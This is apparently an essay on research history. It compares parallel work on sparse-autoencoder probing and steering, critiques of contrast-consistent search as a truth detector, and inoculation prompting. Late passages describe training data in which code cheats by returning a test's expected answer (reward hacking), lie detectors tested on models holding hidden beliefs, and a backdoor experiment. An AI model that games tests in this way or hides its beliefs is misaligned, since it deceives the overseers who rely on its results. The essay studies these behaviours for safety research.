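Earlier contact would have let the researchers share these answers sooner, but it wouldn't have replaced many experiments. The joint paper reports another test of blocking anyway, on Gemma-2-2B, which showed less absorption when few latents were active but worse scores on several other measures.

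The duplicated work was designing the loss, writing and debugging the training code, and explaining absorption to readers. According to the contribution statement in the second post, Bussmann did the implementation, the experiments and the first draft. So the overlap was mostly between two people, and a month's notice would probably have saved one of them a few weeks. The toy model and the Gemma-2-2B benchmarks hardly overlapped, and a merged team would have needed both.

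The effect on publication dates would have been small, and the work might have appeared earlier or later. A merged team might have delayed the first announcement until the benchmarks were ready, so readers could have heard of the method slightly later. The full paper might have come sooner. Its reference list includes web pages accessed on 20 January 2025, so the authors were probably writing it about a month after the posts. Starting a month earlier could have moved the preprint from March to February, but the paper would probably still have gone to the same conference in July.

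If Nabeshima and Bussmann had made contact in November and merged their projects, the result would also have had less independent support, because as it was they wrote separate code and reached the same result on different language models before comparing notes. They could still have kept their code separate until each had a result, but that would have saved much less work.

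## The negative results on sparse autoencoders, January to March 2025

Nabeshima and Bussmann's team were trying to fix a fault in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In the three months after their posts, three other teams tested whether the method was useful at all, and all three found that simpler methods did better. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with simpler ways of steering a language model and detecting concepts inside it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to build better probes from SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used SAEs to detect harmful requests and posted their results on the Alignment Forum in March.

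Paulo and Belrose, of the non-profit research group EleutherAI, made a related criticism in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They reported that an SAE's latents depend heavily on the random numbers used to start its training.

| Date (2025) | Team | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Wu and colleagues, mostly at Stanford | Steering and concept detection in Gemma 2 models | SAEs scored 0.165 at steering, prompting 0.894 |
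| January | Paulo and Belrose, EleutherAI | Training twice with different random seeds | 42% of latents shared in Pythia-160M, 30% in Llama 3 8B |
| 23 February | Kantamneni and colleagues, mostly at MIT | Probing on 113 datasets | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| March | Smith and colleagues, Google DeepMind | Detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts | Linear probes nearly perfect, SAE probes worse |

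### Steering and concept detection

Wu and colleagues built AxBench because nobody had compared the many ways of controlling a language model on one large test. They studied two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Their SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind had trained on these models. For each layer they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written labels for the latents in public SAEs. GPT-4o-mini wrote passages containing each concept. The test set also included difficult counterexamples that used a related word in a different sense.

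The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it. This measure is called AUC, and random guessing scores 0.5. For steering, each method pushed the model toward a concept while it answered ordinary instructions. Another language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

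$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}.$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. Averaged over the four layers, the main results were these:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
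| SAE, latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference of means is a very simple method. It averages the activations on passages with the concept, subtracts the average on passages without it, and uses the result as a direction.

Most of the SAEs' deficit in detection came from their labels. When the team ignored the labels and used training passages to choose the best latent, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That is close to the linear probe's score, but also to the 0.914 of a classifier that only counts words in the text. Wu and colleagues conceded that Neuronpedia's labels lean toward single words and miss more abstract concepts, and that this partly explained the poor results.

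However, choosing better latents did not improve steering. Linear probes beat SAEs in all three teams' detection tests but were even worse than SAEs at steering. Whether a simple method beats SAEs therefore depends on the method and the task.

### Probing under difficult conditions

A linear probe trained on few or unreliable examples can fit coincidental patterns in its training set. Kantamneni and colleagues thought SAEs might help because, if latents stand for real concepts, a probe limited to a few of them would have fewer such patterns to fit.

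"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with classifiers trained on raw activations. It used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a newspaper had run a headline on its front page. Gemma-2-9B processed each text, and a Gemma Scope SAE converted the activations at the last token into latents. The SAE classifier used only the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression, which is an ordinary linear probe.

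To compare the methods fairly, the team imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one with the best validation score, and only then looks at the test data. They measured how much this practitioner gains when SAE probes are added to the options. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than without SAE probes.

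The team hadn't expected SAEs to help much when data was plentiful, so they made the conditions harder. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, reduced one class to as little as 5% of the examples, and flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes gave no improvement on average in any of these settings. The team also tested covariate shift, in which the test texts differ from the training texts. On eight tasks, they made changes such as translating the texts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression again did better than SAE probes overall.

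One of these tasks shows how an SAE can fail. A probe had to recognise the phrase "living room", and one latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. When the team translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent wasn't active on the French phrase.

Kantamneni and colleagues also used Gemma-2-2B to compare eight SAE designs from the previous two years, including Matryoshka, which was meant to fix feature absorption. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant, so the fix made no clear difference.

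### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues trained probes on Gemma-2-9B to detect harmful user requests, a task with an obvious use in AI safety. They then tested the probes on kinds of prompts not seen in training. Like Kantamneni's team, they expected a probe that used a few meaningful latents to rely less on accidental patterns in the training data.

The training set drew on a collection of harmful requests and a collection of harmless instructions. Some of the harmful requests had jailbreaks added, which are phrasings meant to stop a model from refusing. The set also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as questions about how many words a harmful text contained. The unfamiliar test set used other collections, other jailbreaks and other ways of making harmless prompts look harmful. The training set had 4,046 prompts and the unfamiliar test set had 3,850.

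An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe that used a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training set. A probe that used about 20 latents fit the training set and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The SAEs' original training data contained no chat conversations written by the model, so the team trained them further on such conversations, which closed about half the gap.

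They also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. On the unfamiliar prompts, the AUC fell by 0.048 for the original SAEs and by about 0.039 for the retrained ones. The reconstructions had evidently lost some information that the probe needed.

The linear probe scored 0.999, so SAEs could hardly have beaten it. The team had said beforehand that a score close to the probe's would also count in favour of SAEs, but the SAEs didn't get close enough.

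SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to represent question marks. It separated them because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed such differences before the main tests, and this helped the linear probes too. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to SAEs, but Kantamneni and colleagues had used ordinary probes to find similar flaws in other datasets.

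### Different latents from different random seeds

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. They then used an algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other so that the paired directions were as similar as possible on average. They called a latent shared if its encoder and decoder directions led to the same partner and both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the partner's.

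By this definition, 42% of the latents were shared. An EleutherAI blog post on what appears to be the same setup gives 53%, so the exact figure is uncertain. The share was lower in larger SAEs, and only 30% in one with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. With seven more SAEs trained from other seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and many of those were easy to interpret.

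The result depends on the type of SAE. SAEs trained with the classic sparsity penalty shared more latents than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies of smaller classic SAEs had found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

This result makes it hard to believe that an SAE finds the one true list of a model's concepts, but it doesn't show that SAEs are useless. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the latents as a practical way to divide up the activations. Conversely, an SAE could have the same latents for every seed and still perform worse than a linear probe. Answering their question wouldn't have answered the other teams' questions, so by the first of the six checks, their paper isn't part of the same multiple.

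### How many independent verdicts there were

The other three teams didn't all reach their verdicts independently. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the February paper and the March post. Nanda was the main senior author in February, and Rajamanoharan gave advice. Kantamneni and Engels, who ran the February experiments, didn't co-write the March post. The datasets and most of the labour were therefore separate, but the same two researchers helped decide what to test and how to interpret the results in both projects. This pair fails the checks for separate author lists and separate advisers.

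The case for treating Stanford's work as independent is stronger. Wu's team has no authors in common with the other two. In February, Kantamneni and colleagues wrote that they knew of only two earlier negative results on practical tasks, and AxBench wasn't one of them, although it had been public since January. But Wu's team thanked Nanda for suggestions on choosing latents. The groups also overlapped in a large January review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), whose coauthors included Nanda, his DeepMind colleague Arthur Conmy, Max Tegmark of the February paper and Atticus Geiger of AxBench. All of them would have known the usual complaints about SAEs.

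There were therefore two independent assessments, one from Stanford and one from the overlapping MIT and DeepMind projects. Their only shared finding is that a linear probe detects a known concept better than SAE latents do. AxBench is the only one of the three that tested steering, so the other two do not independently confirm its best-known result. There may also be another independent assessment of probing. According to Smith and colleagues, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had recently found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

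Both groups also used the Gemma Scope collection of SAEs for their main results, so a flaw in it could have affected all three projects. Kantamneni's team partly guarded against this by repeating its core results on Llama-3.1-8B with SAEs from another group.

Smith and colleagues called their probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They decided to give SAE research a lower priority because parallel projects had produced similar results and convincing successes were scarce. This was a big change for the Google DeepMind team, which had named scaling up SAEs and studying them further as its two main goals in an earlier progress update.

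Of the three parallel projects named in the March post, only the steering project, by Wu's team, was fully external to DeepMind. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on the probing project with Kantamneni's team. Conmy, who also co-wrote the post, worked with Farrell and Lau on making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

The extra results still seem to have sped up DeepMind's decision, since its own experiment wouldn't have been enough. But the team might have got much of the same evidence by running more experiments itself.

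### How one team reversed its verdict

Kantamneni and Engels had at first reached the opposite conclusion. Around the start of November 2024, they argued in a forum post that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's tools. The post was based on a two-week research sprint in the MATS programme, with Nanda and Rajamanoharan as mentors.

The early results looked encouraging. Across more than 60 datasets and a range of training set sizes, SAE probes beat the alternatives 27% of the time, and 35% of the time when there were fewer than 34 training examples. When 30% of the training labels were wrong, they won on more than 40% of the datasets.

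An Anthropic team had also reported a favourable result in October 2024, when it found that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. For a few months there were two favourable results on SAE probing, and anyone counting agreement between teams would have concluded that it worked.

Part of the reversal came from asking a more practical question. The February paper imagines a practitioner who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. SAE probes can win on a quarter of the datasets and still be no use to this practitioner, who can't tell in advance which quarter. Choosing SAE probes also means accepting their losses on the other datasets, which were largest when training sets were small.

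The sprint had also involved choices that the February paper corrected. Kantamneni and Engels had used test results to decide which SAE to use, which the paper warns can make SAEs look better than they are. But they had also used test results to choose the competing classifiers, which favoured those classifiers.

Other apparent successes disappeared against stronger baselines. The Anthropic team had taken each latent's highest value across all the tokens in a prompt, rather than its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they let the ordinary probes learn how much weight to give each token. For its ordinary probes, the Anthropic team had instead taken the highest value of each raw activation dimension, which works poorly because a single dimension usually has no meaning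 of its own.

During the sprint, the researchers had also found a flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing. One latent told the two apart mainly because the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. An ordinary probe would have exposed the same flaw, so the finding was not the strength of SAEs it had first seemed. When the researchers ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The one advantage SAEs kept was on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where a single latent did considerably better than the ordinary probe on the mislabelled examples.

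The paper with the reversed verdict appeared on 23 February 2025, just under four months after the post. Including the sprint, the team probably took four to five months. They may have known the answer somewhat earlier, but they were still consulting sources for the paper in mid-February.

This directly shows how long one team took to reach a verdict, but the team didn't work in isolation. Nanda and Rajamanoharan were also involved in DeepMind's project, and disappointing results there could have prompted more scepticism about the sprint and so sped up the reversal.

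The case also shows why the date of a team's first result can be misleading. Kantamneni and Engels's two-week sprint showed only that the idea was worth testing. If they had moved on after it, their post would have remained as a second favourable assessment, and other researchers would have had to discover its weaknesses.

### Whether the tests were fair

Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to the March post in its comments. He argued that even if an SAE split the model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe limited to a few of its latents might generalise no better than an ordinary probe. The experiment would then be testing the general claim that classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, rather than a claim specific to SAEs.

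Smith and colleagues had similarly suggested that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly on their test. They wrote that they had become much less sure that an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

Another reader pointed out that the comparison was uneven because an SAE, unlike a linear probe, learns its directions without labels. Its latents also contain less information than the original activations. The model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the dataset's definition, in which case a faithful SAE would learn the model's concept and score worse as a result.

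A member of DeepMind's team replied that the change of mind was based on all the evidence, not just this one experiment. If SAEs are supposed to be practical tools, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. The team member would have been happy with slightly worse results, but thought a large gap meant the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

Both arguments can be right because they concern different claims. The tests are good evidence against using today's SAEs to detect something people can already define and label. They are weaker evidence that SAEs fail to represent what is in the model, although the information missing from SAE reconstructions of the activations does support that claim.

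A reader of the February paper objected to its choice of layer. Kantamneni's team had tested every task on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B because ordinary probes did best there. Some concepts might closely match a few latents at another layer, and testing only layer 20 would miss this. One of the researchers agreed that the choice somewhat favoured ordinary probes but doubted that it made a big difference. Testing each task on several layers would settle the point.

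None of the three teams tested SAEs mainly as a tool for discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for. Peng and colleagues defended this use later in 2025, arguing in their paper's title that researchers should use SAEs "to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts". Their position is compatible with the negative results on probing. Smith and colleagues had also listed generating hypotheses and investigating strange behaviour among the uses that still looked promising.

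### The rebuttals on steering

The steering result from AxBench has held up less well than the probing results. In May 2025 Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued that SAEs are good for steering if researchers select the right latents. They proposed a score that estimates how strongly a latent affects the model's output. A latent can be active whenever a concept appears in the text without making the model write about it, which may be why choosing latents by how well they detect a concept didn't help in AxBench.

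A year later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, returned to the benchmark with better labels. They used posts that users of eleven Stack Exchange forums had tagged with topics such as "baseball". They checked whether each latent was active on posts with a given tag and inactive on the rest. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that did badly on the 2025 score, then kept the 50 best matches.

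With these latents, steering Gemma-2-9B worked far better than AxBench reported. On several forums the scores were about equal to AxBench's figure for LoRA, though still below prompting. As a check, Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 randomly chosen latents and their Neuronpedia labels, and the results largely matched AxBench's. This suggests that the difference came from the labels and the selection of latents.

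But the LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts and the new SAE scores came from the forum tags, so they aren't directly comparable. Prompting also scored higher on the tags, so the tags were probably easier, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that easier concepts can't explain all of the SAEs' improvement, because SAEs had almost caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept.

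AxBench tested a broad sample of labelled latents, whereas the rebuttal tested the ones that best matched a tag. The rebuttal therefore shows that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good one for every concept a user might want to steer toward.

Together, the two papers suggest that AxBench underestimated how well SAEs can steer but was right that prompting steers better. Wu and colleagues had themselves wondered whether better labels would raise the SAEs' scores. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend SAE steering for ordinary products because they regard it as a form of controlled damage to the model. They see more value in it for research, where it can confirm that a label describes what a latent does.

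There was no second Stanford–DeepMind comparison to test this early. If another team had run its own steering benchmark with different labels in early 2025, the weakness might have come to light within weeks. Instead, the first published challenge took about four months to appear, and the detailed one about sixteen.

### Sparse autoencoders in late 2026

In December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described how DeepMind's interpretability team had moved further from its original goal of completely reverse-engineering models, toward work that researchers can check on today's models. One of Nanda's reasons was that simple steering had worked better than more complicated methods in an Anthropic study of whether Claude knew it was being tested.

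The February paper, which Kantamneni and colleagues published at ICML in 2025, has become a reference point, and a software package called *sae probes* lets other researchers run its tests on new SAEs. In an accompanying forum post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team argued that better reconstruction at a given sparsity hadn't led to better probes, and called for training methods that aim directly at usefulness.

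Research on SAEs has continued nonetheless. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long text on the theory of deep learning, gives them their own section and explains that, without further assumptions, no amount of data lets an SAE reliably separate two concepts that always occur together. In October 2026, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) developed the theory further, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) returned to the question of reproducible latents that Paulo and Belrose had raised.

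Jørgensen and Hansen defended SAEs in May 2026 but wrote that the early optimism about them had faded. Researchers now have less reason to expect SAEs to list all of a model's concepts or to replace linear probes, but they still use and study SAEs as one way to find out what a model represents.

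## Criticisms of unsupervised truth detection, spread over 2023

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses a language model's activations to find out which statements the model represents as true. Fewer teams worked on it than on sparse autoencoders, and criticism of it was more spread out. Its three main critics published in March, June and December 2023, while the verdicts on sparse autoencoders came close together in early 2025.

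### How contrast-consistent search works

Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced CCS in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (December 2022). They worried that a model trained to imitate people or please human raters will sometimes output falsehoods even if its activations contain the right answer. An ordinary linear probe is little help with questions that are too hard for people to label reliably. CCS needs no labels and relies instead on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

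The method turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both texts, and the researcher records the activations at the last token. To stop a probe from simply detecting the final word, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and does the same for the "No" texts. The probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, $p(x^+)$ for "Yes" and $p(x^-)$ for "No". Training minimises the average over all pairs of

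$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term, the confidence loss, is large unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. Answers of 0.5 and 0.5 have a confidence loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01. The formula doesn't depend on the right answers or on which of the two groups is the true one. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe twice, treating each group in turn as the true one, and kept the higher accuracy, which can't fall below 50%.

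"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" argued that its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), should find truth because truth has consistency properties "that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, after a correction for bias toward one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

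The result most relevant to safety came from prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. These prompts lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The prompts didn't mislead most of the other models, so this evidence that CCS can detect knowledge a model doesn't express came from a single model.

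### Many probes with similar accuracy

The first detailed experimental criticism, Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, came about three months later, in mid-March 2023. Roger said the original code contained major bugs, and he used a modified version to test CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J. One result favoured the method. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as separate probes, so CCS was finding something the datasets had in common.

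Roger's other results weakened the original claims. Untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets, so 50% was a misleading baseline. He also trained 20 probes in sequence, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. On questions outside the training set, the loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss a probe would get by answering 0.4 to everything. On GPT-J's last layer, adding a remark such as "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much less accurate but didn't affect probes trained with labels.

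Roger still called the research direction promising, and he left open whether CCS had found the model's beliefs. In a comment, Burns agreed with most of the post but disagreed about the 20 probes. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, many different directions will separate them, and the probes may all give the same answers. Roger had compared the probes' accuracy but not their answers to individual questions, so his experiment couldn't rule this out.

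### Probes that detected negation

On 30 June 2023 the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann published a more negative assessment, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They tested CCS on Meta's LLaMA 30b with plain sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes reached a very low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate.

At one layer, the average probability was 0.990 for sentences without a negation and 0.012 for sentences with one. The probe had learned to detect negation, which satisfies both terms of the loss because exactly one sentence in each pair contains a negation. Subtracting the averages should have prevented this, but a shorter forum version, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, specifies that the subtraction failed for probes with an extra layer of neurons. Simple linear probes were no better at finding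 truth, with accuracies of 53% to 56%.

This experiment is weak evidence about CCS in general. LLaMA is the same broad type of model as GPT-J, on which Burns and colleagues had already reported poor results. Levinstein and Herrmann tested only layers 52, 56 and 60 of 60, and a reader of the forum version suggested middle layers would have been a better choice.

Their theoretical argument applies more widely. The probabilities of any statement and its negation sum to one, including statements about what people believe. For any property $P$ of a sentence $x$,

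$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1.$$

If $P$ means "commonly believed", a probe that tracks "true and commonly believed" is as consistent as one that tracks truth. Requiring the probe to obey the other laws of probability would rule out some of these alternatives, but many would remain.

### Arbitrary features that satisfy the loss

In December 2023, a team mostly from Google DeepMind proved a more general result. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, considered any feature $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, for instance whether the question has an even number of letters. Let a probe output $h$ for the "Yes" text and $1-h$ for the "No" text. The loss for each pair is then

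$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0.$$

The probe has a perfect score but may contain no information about the answers. Levinstein and Herrmann's negation detector is roughly the case where $h$ is 1 for every question. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows how to turn any trained probe into another that has the same loss and gives any chosen set of answers.

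The theorems establish that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can represent them, as Farquhar and colleagues point out. The team therefore ran experiments, mainly on DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B, to see which features the method picks up in practice.

In one experiment, researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS accuracy on whether the reviews were positive fell to 50%, and many of the probes distinguished the two words perfectly. A probe that only detected "Banana" would have had a high loss, because it would have given the same probability to both texts in a pair, which contain the same added word. To get a low loss, the probe had to combine the added word with the "positive" or "negative" label at the end of the text.

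In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, which is close to an instruction to agree with her. The team also acknowledged that the probes might have been detecting only whether her word matched the label, rather than her opinion.

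The effect was weaker when Alice's opinion was only implied. In a topic-classification test, Alice always answered wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes matched her answers about companies, while the other unsupervised methods mostly still gave the right answer.

Finally, the team compared CCS with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most and does not use consistency. The two methods gave similar answers. Scott Emmons had already pointed out in May 2023 that this simpler method was 97% to 98% as effective as CCS on Burns and colleagues' own figures. Most of CCS's performance evidently came from the contrast pairs, and little from the new loss.

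In a summary of the work, Farquhar and colleagues wrote that they had been keen to apply CCS. They were now more than 95% confident that it was unlikely to help alignment directly, and 70% confident that the same was true of consistency-based methods in general.

### Successively stronger verdicts

The three critics reached different conclusions. Roger found that CCS picked out one of many directions that worked about equally well. Levinstein and Herrmann found a simple case in which CCS failed and gave a reason to expect more failures. Farquhar and colleagues proved that its loss can't distinguish knowledge from an arbitrary feature, and found such features in practice. Under the check for matching findings, these count as a sequence of results rather than a multiple.

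The DeepMind team also knew the earlier work. They cited Roger and the two philosophers, adopted Roger's random-probe baseline and explained what their paper added. They thanked Burns and Roger for discussions and comments on drafts, and Levinstein for comments or conversations.

Levinstein and Herrmann may have worked without knowing of Roger's post. They neither cite nor thank any of the earlier critics of CCS in their June paper. In the journal version they add thanks to Nora Belrose, who had suggested the idea behind Roger's series of perpendicular probes, but she may have commented after June. Even if they worked fully independently, they found something different from what Roger had found.

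Others were publishing on CCS too. In December 2022, the month the method appeared, Huben suggested that a model good at role-play might have many truth-like features. On 5 August 2023, Angsten and Hays reported in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* that CCS can fail when the training questions don't have equal numbers of each answer. In November, Fry, Fallows and colleagues examined the method's loss function in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*. Including Emmons, at least seven individuals or teams published on CCS in about a year, so it is only a rough example of a method with little crowding.

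The criticisms duplicated little of each other's work, but the strongest result came a year after the method. Almost all of that result could have been produced sooner. The main proof takes one line, and the experiments took their film reviews and one of their language models from the original paper. Someone with the right idea could probably have published a simpler version within weeks. More teams at the start would have raised the chance that one of them had the idea, though it may look more obvious now than it did then.

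### Unsupervised truth detection since 2023

Later researchers have tried to repair CCS and understand it better. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addressed the problem that the most prominent feature left after the usual normalisation may not be knowledge. Schouten and Bloem (2025) reformulated CCS as a standard matrix problem with an exact solution, and this version performed about as well as the original.

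The broader goal has still not been achieved. Roger returned to it in March 2026 as a co-author of *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), which tested ways of steering models on tasks too hard for people to supervise. No technique reliably did well on the paper's three challenges.

Lie detectors that use labels also have trouble. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and found that activation-based detectors did much worse on them than on models that were only prompted to lie. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. Huben had raised a similar worry about role-play almost four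 years earlier.

### Time from method to first criticism

Roger's post appeared about three months after CCS. AxBench, the first of the 2025 verdicts on sparse autoencoders, appeared about sixteen months after the September 2023 paper. One could conclude that crowding slows criticism, perhaps because researchers who have invested in a popular method are reluctant to test it.

Part of the difference comes from comparing unlike events. Roger described faults in a method he still thought promising, as the feature absorption paper did for sparse autoencoders, while AxBench compared the method with simpler alternatives. Matching similar events gives a smaller difference in the last row:

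| Event | CCS, from December 2022 | Sparse autoencoders, from September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed account of a fault | 3 months (Roger) | 12 months (feature absorption) |
| Simpler methods do about as well or better | 5 months (Emmons) | 16 months (AxBench) |
| A Google DeepMind team loses confidence | 12 months | 18 months |

The figures for sparse autoencoders may also be too high, since Kantamneni and colleagues knew of two earlier negative results on practical tasks.

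Several explanations for the remaining difference don't involve crowding. One is that CCS was meant only to find truth, so failing at that counted against the whole method. Sparse autoencoders were meant to help with many tasks, so even after a poor result on probing, they could still be useful for steering or discovering unknown concepts.

CCS also took much less compute to test. Each probe needed about 600 training questions per dataset and had one weight for each number in the activation, or 1,024 for UnifiedQA. By comparison, Anthropic trained its 2023 autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors. The 2025 teams also had Gemma Scope, which did not exist in autumn 2023.

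The claim for CCS was also easier to refute. Burns and colleagues had stated a condition that they said few features other than truth would satisfy, so critics only had to find other features that did. They had also used questions with known answers, so anyone could check a probe's accuracy. Sparse autoencoders can't be checked this way on a real language model.

CCS may have attracted fewer teams because its problems came to light quickly, since researchers tend to leave a method once someone has found serious faults in it. Comparing only two methods cannot separate this effect from any effect the number of teams has on how quickly criticism appears.

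## Inoculation prompting, October 2025

In early October 2025, two teams that had arranged to publish together released the same training technique under the same name on the same day. They reached the same conclusion, unlike the critics of CCS, who had published months apart and reached different ones.

Both papers have the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) did their work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes of advanced AI. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) did theirs in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic.

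### How the technique works

Suppose every solution in a training set of coding problems cheats. Each problem shows one test that the code must pass, and the solution returns that test's expected answer. A model fine-tuned on these solutions learns to cheat too. This is a form of reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task.

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts but not the solutions. The researcher adds a line to each prompt asking for code that passes the test shown and fails on anything else. After training, the researcher leaves the line out, and the model cheats less than one trained on the same solutions without the line.

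Both teams explained this in roughly the same way. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to lower the loss $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives the training answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. Suppose the model gives a cheating answer to the plain prompt with probability 0.001, so the loss is about 6.9. If the added line raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7, so training has much less to correct. The model can keep its ordinary behaviour as the default because the instruction already accounts for the cheating.

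To test the idea, Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, then how well it worked as an inoculation. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of their five cases. In the fifth, no instruction made the model cheat before training, yet some still worked as inoculations. The team suspected that this model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, was ignoring them at first.

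In a different test, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish, although the phrase doesn't mention the language. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect against capitals.

### What each team tested

The two sets of experiments hardly overlap:

| | Tan and colleagues | Wichers and colleagues |
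|---|---|---|
| Main models | GPT-4.1, with repeats on Qwen2.5 models | Qwen-2-7B, Mixtral, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2B |
| Where the added line goes | System prompt | User's message |
| Unwanted behaviour | Speaking Spanish or using capitals, broad misalignment, a backdoor, a fondness for owls | Cheating on tests, relying on a misleading clue, sycophancy, toxicity |
| Main question about side effects | Does the model keep the narrow skill and its general abilities? | Does the model still learn the new skill? |

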